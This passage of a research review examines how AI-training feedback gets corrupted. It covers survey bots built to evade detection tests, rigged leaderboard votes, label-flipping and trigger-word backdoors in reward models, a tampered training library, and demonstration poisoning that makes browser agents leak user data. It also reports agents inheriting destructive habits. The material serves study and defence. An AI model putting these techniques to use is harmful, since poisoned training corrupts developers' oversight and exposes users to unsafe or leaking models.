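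Even the flagged responses on MTurk may not have come from modern agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that Gordon's team tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that most of the flagged responses came from the simple scripts that have troubled online surveys for decades. The worst figures in both studies come from MTurk, which has since announced that it will take no new customers from the end of July 2026.

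Fully autonomous agents exist outside the laboratory. Robinson's undated post *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that the survey company CloudResearch had begun catching them, at less than 0.1% of its traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that 10.8% of respondents on CloudResearch's Connect platform failed their tests. Robinson's figure is far lower, but it counts only agents that worked with no person involved and that the company caught.

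Both teams may have missed the best agents. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could evade their detection tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the tests were, but never caught a seventh, whose designer knew the tests fully and could practise against them. That agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finish in about 8, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Nobody would run it to earn the payment, but someone who wanted to change the results might be willing to spend that much.

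### From surveys to labelling

The general lessons probably apply to the people who train AI models: some paid workers will use AI when it is convenient, asking them not to helps a little, and the choice of platform can matter more than any instruction. The percentages do not apply, because some differences in the work would raise them and others would lower them.

A survey respondent answers once, for a dollar or two, while a contractor may do the same kind of task for weeks. This gives reviewers more work to compare, but it also gives the contractor time to learn the checks. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, knowing the tests made the difference between an agent that failed every time and one that never failed. OpenAI's contractors may therefore have good reason not to share their suspicions. Pay also affects whether using an agent is profitable. An agent that costs $6.23 per task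 loses money on a $1 survey but makes money on a labelling task that pays $20.

A bigger problem is that most of these studies detect AI use through writing. A critique of a response can be long enough to show a chatbot's style, but a preference label is only a click. Xu and Malkin found that 67.4% of the people they suspected of using AI answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although every chatbot they tried got it right. They suggest that the suspected users had AI write their text answers but rushed through the other questions themselves. A labelling worker who did the same would submit a polished critique with a hastily chosen preference label.

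*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations of texts on which reasonable people could differ. Some of the annotators saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, so a reviewer looking for hurried work would not have detected them. They did make people more confident, and people adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Using those labels to grade language models raised the models' scores.

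The researchers provided the AI suggestions themselves, so this experiment measured the effect of AI help, not how often workers seek it. It shows that even sensible help can move human labels closer to a model's. If many workers consult the same model, they will also tend to make the same mistakes.

Ordinary carelessness may be more common than any of these problems. Gordon's team found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times as large as the effect of agents or AI help. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), by Prolific's chief executive, puts the cost of one good respondent at $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other panels' members. Prolific runs a panel of the first type, so the comparison is partly marketing.

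There are no comparable figures for demonstrations. None of these teams studied people who were paid to record themselves using a website. The obvious way for those people to cheat would be to have a browser agent do the task.

### Votes from anonymous visitors

Paid platforms have accounts to inspect, but a page that anyone can open provides much less information for checking respondents. A team of podiatry researchers encountered this problem in September 2025, after sharing a survey through social media and professional groups. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that most were AI-generated, according to *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*.

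Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, collected preferences from anonymous visitors in a similar way. A visitor typed a prompt, received answers from two models, and voted before learning which models they were. The site combined the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to train reward models on preference labels. Someone who wanted to promote one company's model first had to work out which answer came from it.

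In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. They found in an offline simulation of the site that an attacker could then change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes.

Waiting for the right model to appear is slow, however. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, noted that the site had over 190 models, so each took part in only about 1% of comparisons. An attacker would therefore need about 100,000 comparisons to cast a thousand useful votes. They found a quicker method, which works because a model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores. A vote against the model ranked just above the target can help the target even when the target is not in the comparison. Using about 1.7 million of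 the site's past votes, they showed that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank.

Careless votes can distort rankings even without a deliberate attack. Zhao, Rush and Goyal calculated in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025) that if 10% of votes came from careless or hostile visitors, a model could move by up to five places. As in Westwood's polls, a small share of responses has a large effect because neighbouring competitors are nearly tied.

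Moving a model up a ranking is easier than changing how a model behaves. A ranking adds up votes for named models, while a reward model has to learn from the content of the responses, and a thousand votes for whatever one company's chatbot wrote may not teach it anything consistent. The rigging studies do establish, however, that an outsider could recognise the comparisons that mattered and vote on them as planned.

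Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on countermeasures. The site already limited how fast a visitor could vote, looked for malicious users, and used Cloudflare to block bots. The developers were adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from programs. Huang and colleagues estimated that these measures would make an attack substantially more expensive. The measures make votes harder to automate and accounts harder to obtain, so they do little against real people who have agreed on how to vote.

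## What false preference labels do to a reward model

The harm from a false preference label depends largely on which comparison it belongs to. Random errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores but usually leave the responses in the right order. If someone aims a few hundred false labels at one subject, the model can score worse responses above better ones on that subject while still ranking everything else correctly. Both effects follow from the Bradley-Terry model.

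### Errors that fall at random

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and something reverses each label with probability e. The developer sees a vote for A either because a person chose A and the label survived, or because a person chose B and the label flipped. The observed probability is therefore

p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

With enough data, the reward model learns the score difference that reproduces p'. This difference, the margin, is

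margin = log(p' / (1 − p')).

| Share of labels reversed | Margin if 90% of people prefer A | Margin if 60% of people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The margin shrinks but keeps its sign as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, because the first formula can be rearranged as p' − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). In a finite dataset, however, chance can hide a small margin more easily than a large one. For a close pair, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to identify the better response with the same confidence, or about six times as many at e = 0.3.

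Smaller margins also weaken the later training. Reinforcement learning usually balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, a margin m multiplies the original model's odds of producing A rather than B by exp(m/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, the clean margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds by nine, while the margin that remains after 30% of labels flip multiplies them by less than two. Both reward models would pass a test that checks only whether they rank A above B.

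### Errors aimed at one subject

Suppose the developer has 100,000 labels, of which 200 concern one subject, and that people pick the better response 90% of the time. An attacker reverses 150 of those 200 labels, chosen at random. Within the subject, e is 0.75, so p' is 0.3 and the margin is −0.85. The reward model now scores the worse response higher on that subject, although the attacker changed only 0.15% of all the labels. If the attacker had spread the 150 reversals randomly across the whole dataset, the typical margin would have fallen only from 2.20 to 2.18.

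An attacker who can see the labels needs fewer flips. About 180 of the 200 labels favour the better response. Reversing 80 of these produces a tie, and reversing 120 produces the margin of −0.85. An accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the problem. If the subject makes up 0.2% of the test pairs, getting all of them wrong lowers the score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

This calculation treats the subject as separate from the rest of the data. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all subjects, so honest labels on related subjects may partly correct the error, or the error may spread to those subjects.

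### Whether people notice, and whether accuracy reveals it

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone alters their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of AI responses to compare. After half of the choices, a new page displayed the chosen response and asked why the person had chosen it. Four times per person, the page displayed the rejected response instead, under a heading that presented it as the person's choice.

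The workers objected in 18 of the 200 cases and missed the swap in the other 182 (91%). The true miss rate for such workers is probably between 86% and 94%. Thirty-nine of the 50 workers missed all four swaps. In 42 cases people gave reasons that fitted the substituted response, and one person praised a substitute full of factual errors as specific and accurate. In another 69 cases the reason still described the response the person had originally picked, so a reviewer who compared reasons with labels could have caught up to 38% of the swaps that the workers missed.

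A swap might be easier to notice on a labelling page than on Wu's page, because labelling pages often keep both responses visible and Wu's displayed only one. Still, the result suggests that a confirmation page is a weak safeguard.

Replacing the people with language models would not solve this. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the error when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning and kept only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Models also changed their choices when someone who favoured the other response asked them to reconsider, with the median model switching 91.4% of the time.

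Wu then measured how randomly flipped labels affect real reward models. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) on the results. The average margin halved at 16.3% false labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

By the formula above, the halving point is about 19% for a pair on which 90% of people agree, and at most 25% for any pair. Gemma's figure is higher, presumably because a model trained on a single pass through the data does not reach the ideal fit that the formula assumes. The labels were also noisy before Wu changed them, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

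Accuracy showed little of the false labels' effect. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on new pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But with 10% reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

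The damage also depended on which pairs Wu corrupted. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This seems to contradict the gradient calculation for a single pair, in which a false label produces the largest gradient when the right answer is obvious. Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. The language models also accepted a false account of their choice most readily on these pairs.

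Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the one it scored highest. Wu then scored the chosen responses with a model trained on clean labels. As the share of false labels rose, the chosen responses beat a random pick by less, and at 50% they were no better than random. The corrupted reward models nevertheless gave their choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Even the model trained on pure noise tended to score longer responses higher. Statistical tests could detect 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a clean reference that a developer would not normally have.

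### Attackers who control only the labels

A worker, or malware on a worker's machine, may be able to change which response a record marks as better, but not the responses themselves. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents RankPoison, a method such an attacker could use to choose the labels. It aims to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce, without making it noticeably less safe.

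RankPoison starts with comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response, because reversing those labels rewards longer responses. It uses a clean reward model to discard pairs whose responses differ greatly in safety, then reverses the labels of the remaining pairs that differ most in length, up to 5% of the dataset. The researchers applied this to a public safety dataset, trained a reward model on the altered data, and used that model to train LLaMA-7B. They compared RankPoison with a cruder attack that reversed 5% of the labels, chosen at random from the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

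| | Clean labels | Cruder attack | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Answers rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

Answers became 36% longer, while the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one point. The attack also increased harmful answers by a third, though the cruder attack nearly doubled them. Wang and colleagues also made the effect depend on a trigger by reversing only comparisons whose question contained the word "How". With the trigger, 70% of answers were longer than the clean model's, compared with 54% without it. The backdoor therefore had some effect without the trigger, but the attacker did not need to insert any odd text that a reviewer might notice.

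*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies more targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a reward model to favour or disfavour particular outcomes. Some of the attacks use gradients to work out which labels to flip for the greatest effect. Simpler ones flip the labels on the comparisons that most resemble the target. The simpler attacks often worked as well as the gradient-based ones, and sometimes much better.

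In the language model safety experiment, attacks that reversed 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Attacks on robot control and product recommendations often needed to reverse between 1% and 10%. Existing defences against poisoned data, such as filtering out suspicious records, did not work consistently. Wu and colleagues expected an attacker to corrupt the labels through fake accounts, bribed annotators, or malware that submits false comparisons from a user's device.

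Later work looked for the smallest number of flips that achieves a given effect. Flipping a label changes its contribution to the gradient by the same amount, whatever the difference between the two scores. When the scores differ by 2, the flip swaps a push of 0.12 for an opposite push of 0.88, or the reverse, which is a change of 1. When the scores are equal, both pushes are 0.5 and the change is again 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this property to attack a simplified form of DPO. An attacker who knows the desired change in the gradient can search for the smallest set of flips whose fixed contributions add up to it. The same mathematics can sometimes prove to a defender that no set of K flips would be enough.

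Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, found that an attacker usually has many sets of flips to choose from. Suppose the reward model calculates a score by weighting n features of a response. For comparison i, let φ_i be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let θ_i be 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 otherwise. The loss is smallest when

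Σ_i φ_i σ(r·φ_i) = Σ_i φ_i θ_i,

where r contains the weights and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The labels appear only in the sum on the right, which consists of n numbers. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model. When a dataset has far more comparisons than features, an attacker can often replace one set of flips with a smaller one.

Kusaka and colleagues used this to reduce the number of labels that RankPoison flips. They needed 20–30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF and 8–13% fewer on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons. With only 3,820 comparisons there was no reduction, because the models had about as many features as there were comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the reduced attack was also weaker, lengthening one model's answers by 27% instead of 55%. The theory assumes that features stay fixed during training, but these models' features could change.

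In RankPoison, the attacker can see the whole dataset and reverse any label. A vendor that delivers the whole dataset could do this, but a single worker sees only their own queue and could not choose the best 5% of everyone's comparisons to reverse. Wu and colleagues also considered attackers who know only part of the data, which is closer to a worker's position.

### Attackers who also write the prompts

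Many workers write prompts as well as judge responses, so an attacker can put a secret word into the data and attach a behaviour to it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), a malicious worker ends a harmful request with a trigger word and marks the more harmful response as better. The attacker hopes to train a model that behaves safely until someone uses the trigger, and then complies with any request.

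Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by editing an existing Anthropic dataset. After they poisoned 0.5% of it, or 212 conversations, a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the safer response only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73.3%. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than before the attack, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

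The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned about 5% of the data, ten times as much as the reward model required. The attacker doesn't supply or label any responses during PPO, so the language model must produce harmful text by itself before the reward model can reinforce it. This may seldom happen when few prompts are poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attack covered a single subject, such as murder, or if PPO went through the data twice.

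Rando and Tramèr thought it would probably be impractical for one person to do five per cent of the labelling in a large project. Their setup also favoured the attacker, because nobody checked the labels and PPO reused the prompts from the reward model's training. Using separate prompts for PPO would keep the trigger out of that stage, unless the attacker could insert it some other way.

Methods without a separate reward model may offer less protection. DPO, for example, trains the language model directly on the false labels, so the model doesn't have to generate the harmful response first. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the preferences was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. The two experiments measured success differently, so they don't establish that DPO is ten times as vulnerable.

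### Ordinary users who only vote

A chatbot's users choose their prompts and rate the replies, but they can't write the replies. Hillel and colleagues worked around this by asking the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one. When the model produced the false one, the simulated user gave it a thumbs-up. The random choice matters because the vote would change the model little if it already favoured the false statement, and there would be nothing to reward if the model never produced it.

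The researchers first established an upper bound on how much false information the training method can instil by giving themselves full control over the contents of a record, which no user has. They wrote false claims about imaginary entities directly into the training data, making up 10% of 2,000 records, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters using KTO. The model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers.

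The attack was weaker with only a user's access. The share of multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the false claim rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the user also included the question they wanted the model to get wrong. The attack used only 200 poisoned records, which one person could supply. On open-ended questions about the imaginary entities, however, the model went back to its original answers. In a later test where 5,000 of the 10,000 records were poisoned, it repeated the false claims only 16% of the time.

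The attack worked better when it encouraged something the model could already do. It made the model write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Results under DPO were much weaker for false facts, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable. After the main attacks, the model showed no meaningful loss of ability on a general knowledge test.

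### Whether the number or the share of false labels matters

Researchers have found evidence that an attacker needs to falsify a certain percentage of the labels, but also that a few hundred false labels are enough whatever the size of the dataset. If the attacker needs 5% of a million labels, the attack takes 50,000 false records and probably many accounts, whereas one person can supply a few hundred in a week.

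Hillel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and clean records separately while planting false financial news. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records, and adding clean ones made little difference. They cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of examples needed to poison a language model is nearly constant regardless of the size of its training data.

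Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite from their trigger-word experiment, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. (Rando also co-wrote the paper with Souly.) Running PPO twice over data with 3% poisoning gives the model more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *PoisonBench* that an attack's effect has a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data. That settles the question only if the size of the dataset also varies, because in a dataset of fixed size the number and the share rise together.

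The example of 200 comparisons on one subject suggests that both findings could be right, because honest labels help when they concern the behaviour under attack. If the developer adds 900,000 honest labels on other subjects, the 150 false labels fall from 0.15% of the data to 0.015%, but the margin stays at −0.85. Adding 200 honest labels on the same subject instead raises the margin to +0.41, and the attack fails.

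A fixed number of false votes may be enough to establish a claim about an imaginary animal, because nobody else is likely to rate such claims. By contrast, a backdoor that overrides safety training on every subject has to compete with many honest labels about harmful requests. During PPO, the share of poisoned prompts also determines how often the model encounters the trigger. Developers should therefore worry most about rare subjects, where they have the fewest honest labels, and take little reassurance from a low overall rate of false labels.

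### From small open models to deployed ones

All of these attacks are simulations, mostly on open models with no more than 13 billion parameters. Size alone does not seem to protect a model. Rando and Tramèr found that models with 7 and 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate, and Fu and colleagues found that larger models were not always more resistant. In Wu's experiment, Gemma tolerated more random errors than the much smaller DeBERTa, but the two also have different designs, so size may not be the reason.

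Other differences are harder to judge. Large developers reject bad batches, combine several sources of feedback and test models before release, which should make an attack more difficult. They also retrain repeatedly on new feedback, which gives an attacker more than one chance. Hillel and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 followed their instruction to choose at random, producing the false statement 43% of the time. But they could not retrain GPT-5 on the resulting votes or test the private safeguards of commercial systems.

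Feedback has already changed a deployed model in ways its developer did not want. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in GPT-4o. That case did not involve an attacker, and it does not show how many false votes an attacker would need. Deployed systems use the same kinds of loss function as the small models, so targeted false labels should have the same kind of effect on them, but the percentages from small models are a poor guide to how many would be needed.

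### A dishonest training platform

An attacker can also change labels after they reach the developer. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) consider a developer who trains a model with someone else's software. One open-source library for this purpose has had more than 8 million downloads. In their attack, a tampered version of such a library looks for comparisons about a chosen subject, reverses their labels, and then trains the reward model as usual.

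In Entezami and Naseh's simulation, a developer wanted to reduce hate speech, and the platform used a classifier to find the relevant comparisons. When the platform reversed all of them, the accuracy of a reward model based on GPT-2 fell from 66.7% to 63.4%. When it reversed a quarter of them, accuracy fell by only one point. A developer who saw these figures might blame ordinary noise in the labels. The researchers report that language models trained with the corrupted reward models moved towards the behaviour the developer was trying to remove.

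Checks on workers and their browsers cannot prevent correct labels from being altered after they arrive. A developer could keep its own copy of the labels and compare it with the data the training software uses, but the comparison would have to run outside that software to work.

### Steering a model with honest labels

Someone who decides which worker judges which item can influence a model without changing any labels. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of two people who can each judge one response. Alice tends to find health advice unsafe, and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health response and Bob the political one produces more "unsafe" labels than the reverse. Either way, both people answer truthfully and do the same amount of work, and each response gets one judgement.

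Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying judgements that people had already made. A simulated organiser used each person's past answers to predict how they would judge new items, then assigned the work to push the results up or down. Every person kept the same workload and every item the same number of judges. The tests on chatbot safety also kept the same mix of demographic groups judging each item. With workloads fixed, the organiser can't shift the overall results by reassigning people who are equally strict about everything, because they add the same amount of strictness whichever items they judge. It has to exploit differences in how people judge different subjects.

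In one test on the safety of chatbot replies, 104 people judged three replies each. A model trained on neutrally assigned judgements flagged 16% of new replies as unsafe, while one trained on steered assignments flagged 72%. The effect was much smaller in other tests. When the same data was divided differently, the increase was 5 percentage points. In one design with more judgements, the change ranged from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 6.1, depending on which neutral assignments served as the comparison. These models were trained on ratings of single items, so the figures may not apply to reward models trained on pairs.

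In a separate test using people's ratings of hazards in road videos, the organiser could push a model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers shuffled which videos each person's past answers were paired with, the difference between upward and downward steering disappeared.

One remedy tested was to fix half the assignments in advance, using a public rule that ignored people's past answers. This reduced the gap between the models steered up and those steered down from 7.0 points to 2.8 without reducing the amount of feedback. To check for this kind of steering, a developer needs to know who judged each item and what information the organiser had when assigning the work.

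## What corrupted demonstrations do to an imitating model

A false step in a demonstration affects a model more directly than a false preference label does, because behavioural cloning trains the model to reproduce the recorded actions. An attacker can also change only the recorded screens and leave the actions intact. Because each step depends on earlier ones, a model that copies one bad click may land on a page that no demonstration covers and then make another mistake.

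A demonstration may be bad because the worker was careless, because the worker secretly had another model produce it, or because someone poisoned it. Careless work makes the trained model slower and less reliable. A demonstration from another model may be competent but pass on that model's habits. Poisoning can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged, so ordinary tests miss it.

### How one wrong step leads to others

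Suppose that a task takes T steps and that a cloned model makes a mistake with probability e at each step while it is on familiar pages. If it always recovers at once, it makes eT wrong steps on average. If instead its first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the task, a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding up these costs gives an average of at most

e(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

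which grows roughly with the square of T. With e at 1%, the exact averages are:

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the model recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

If a model never recovers from a mistake, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the damage. Bad demonstrations add to the damage by raising e, the chance of a mistake at each step. If e rises from 1% to 2% in a 20-step task, the model's chance of finishing without a mistake falls from 82% to 67%.

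A model that never recovers is the worst case in this calculation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding error as milder when a model chooses from separate actions, and cites a 2024 result that a different training loss can stop error from growing harmfully with task length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as a robot's movements, errors can grow exponentially with task length, even in a stable system. Browser agents mostly choose separate actions and can undo many wrong clicks with the back button, so they are probably closer to the milder case until they submit a form or place an order.

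### Careless and inefficient demonstrations

Developers often keep a demonstration if it completed the task, but a successful demonstration can still teach a model bad habits. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, trained four versions of a robot model to move blocks with two arms. Each version learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. From the cleanest set to the worst, the average demonstration path grew by 21.5 cm and the robot's path by 19.4 cm, so the model reproduced about 90% of the extra distance, but it reproduced only about 45% of the extra jerkiness. The model trained on the worst set took 29% longer to do the task.

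The Maniformer team also studied demonstrations whose recordings left out something the operator knew. The robot had to use its nearer arm to pick up a block that started outside its camera's view. When operators who knew where the block was reached straight for it in the demonstrations, the trained robot chose the correct arm in about half of 30 trials, no better than chance. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the trained robot chose correctly every time. A recording of web work has the same gap when the worker remembers a price from another tab or reads a code off a phone.

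Consistent errors in demonstrations do more harm than random ones. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) corrupted 40% of the demonstrations for a simulated robot arm. Shaky movements, loops and early cut-offs lowered the trained model's success rate from 72.0% to 55.3%. When the arm instead dropped the object partway through each corrupted demonstration, success fell from 62.7% to 36.0%. Bedi suggests that random wobbles average out over many demonstrations, while a specific wrong action at a specific moment does not. The best filter recovered nearly all of the first loss but less than half of the second. These effect sizes are rough because the simulator was very simple and each figure is an average of only three training runs.

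The closest evidence from browsers comes from recordings of AI agents. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model trained on 2,322 successful recordings completed 41.5% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. A model trained on the same recordings plus 677 failed ones completed 37.0%, but with only 381 tasks in the test, the difference could be chance. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports a larger difference on another browser benchmark. An agent trained on raw recordings completed 24.0% of tasks, compared with 31.0% after filtering and 33.3% when a model also rewrote the reasoning attached to each step.

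Filtering out failed recordings does not remove every bad step. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) notes that successful recordings may contain wrong actions and failed ones correct actions. Some agents repeat an action when stuck, and the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) warns that training on those repeats teaches a model to loop.

Recordings with more mistakes can train worse agents, even when they also show how to recover from those mistakes. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) tested this with agents that type commands into a computer. For the same tasks, the longest successful recordings, which contained more errors, trained worse agents than the shortest ones. Human impressions of quality are not a reliable guide either. In the robot experiments in *CUPID* (2025), the demonstrations that people rated higher did not always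 train better models.

### Demonstrations that another model produced

Secret use of an AI agent may not lower the quality of the data. In the MolmoWeb comparison, demonstrations from an agent trained a better model than demonstrations from people. But a developer who doesn't know that an agent did the work also doesn't know which model their own model is copying. Which model made the recordings can matter even when they contain no visible errors. The study of command-line agents compared error-free recordings of the same tasks by four models, and those from DeepSeek-V3.2 trained the strongest agents.

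A model can also pass on a habit that its recordings never show. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a "teacher" model to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting an account instead of suspending it. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks. The researchers removed every plan that contained a word from a long list, which included "delete" and "purge", and trained a "student" model on the rest.

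When a task could reasonably be handled with either a destructive or a reversible action, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% before this training. Some of the increase came from the style of the plans, since a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. In another test, the students could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect. The first student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, and the comparison student did so in 11.2%. When another language model inspected every plan, it removed one out of 1,200, which did not reduce the effect.

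The results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. The student also learned only from this one teacher, whereas a cheating worker's recordings would be mixed with other people's. Dang and colleagues found a smaller effect when the teacher and student came from different model families. They also gave a teacher a destructive habit that appeared only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit the habit, though the teacher may have learned it too weakly. A worker who secretly uses an agent therefore seems more likely to spread the agent's general tendencies than a hidden backdoor, unless somebody has tampered with what the agent sees.

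### Why a small share of poisoned records can be enough

The loss in behavioural cloning is smallest when the probability the model gives each action matches how often that action was recorded in the same situation. Suppose 1,000 recordings include a checkout page. In 990 of them, the worker clicks "continue". In the other ten, the page contains a small badge, and the recorded action is to share the customer's address. The harmful action makes up only 1% of the records, but it is the only action recorded with the badge, so the loss is smallest when the model gives it a probability of 100% whenever the badge appears.

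A model that has learned to recognise the badge will therefore share the address nearly every time the badge appears, and almost never otherwise. Adding 9,000 clean recordings without the badge does not change this, because the address is still shared in 100% of the recordings with the badge. The attacker still needs enough examples for the model to learn the link between the badge and the action, so an attack can fail completely with a few dozen recordings and succeed with slightly more.

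### Poisoned recordings and poisoned web pages

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors of this kind in agents that browse websites or use software tools. The backdoors were meant to make an agent send private information to an outside server whenever a harmless-looking piece of text appeared. An attacker could supply poisoned recordings, publish a base model that already contained the backdoor, or alter the web pages and tools that an AI agent used while recording demonstrations.

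The browser data in the first attack consisted of about 45,000 pairs, each matching a screen with an action. The smallest number of poisoned pairs that had any effect was 225, and poisoning 454, or 1%, made the trained agent leak information in 99.1% of tests with the trigger. Each pair is a single step, so a worker who falsified one step per demonstration would have to submit 454 demonstrations to poison that many. The tool-using agent learned from 4,000 whole recordings. Poisoning 40 of them had no effect, poisoning 80 made the agent leak information about 1% of the time, and poisoning 100 made it leak 97.1% of the time.

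The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones. Further reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised one tool-using agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 45.3% but left its leak rate at 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the agent could leak the data and still complete it.

The leak was possible partly because the researchers had given the browser agent an action for sending data to other services. They also tried a backdoor that sent the agent to the attacker's website. It worked 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would soon notice.

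In the second attack, a developer unknowingly starts with a backdoored model and trains it on clean data. The leak rate stayed above 90% for the tool-using agents and at 100% for the browser agents. Training on clean demonstrations may therefore fail to remove a backdoor already in the model.

In the third attack, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, an AI agent collecting demonstrations opens a page that contains hidden instructions and obeys them. The attack works even when the demonstrator is honest and the recorder accurately saves what happened. In the experiment, other models judged whether each recording made sense, but 1,242 poisoned samples still ended up in a set of about 54,000. An agent trained on this data leaked information in 91.7% of tasks when it encountered the same hidden text, compared with 41% before the training. For the tool-using agent, the rate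 rose from 17% to 100%.

This exact attack does not work on an honest human worker, who cannot see the hidden text, but it could work if a worker secretly hands the task to an AI agent. An attacker could also mislead an honest worker by changing visible content, such as a product's price. If the recorder saves the altered page, the demonstration still shows a person sensibly choosing the lowest price. But if it saves the original page, the choice looks wrong, and the model learns to pick the more expensive product. Boisvert and colleagues did not test attacks on human demonstrators.

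They did test several defences, most of which performed badly:

| Defence | Browser agent | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
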